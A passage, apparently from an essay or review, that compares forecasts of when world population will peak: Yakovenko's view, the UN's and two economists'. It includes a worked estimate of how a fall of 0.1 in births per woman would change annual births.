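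Yakovenko accepts that the peak could come a decade or two after 2030, and says this delay would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is reasonable for a historian of the last twelve thousand years, but a government planning schools and pensions needs to know in which decade the peak will come.

It is harder to choose between the UN and the two economists, because both allow for birth rates and differ mainly over how far those rates will fall. It will take a long time to tell from the world total who is right. If women have 0.1 fewer children on average, there will be about 6 million fewer births a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the population but more than 4 per cent of all births.
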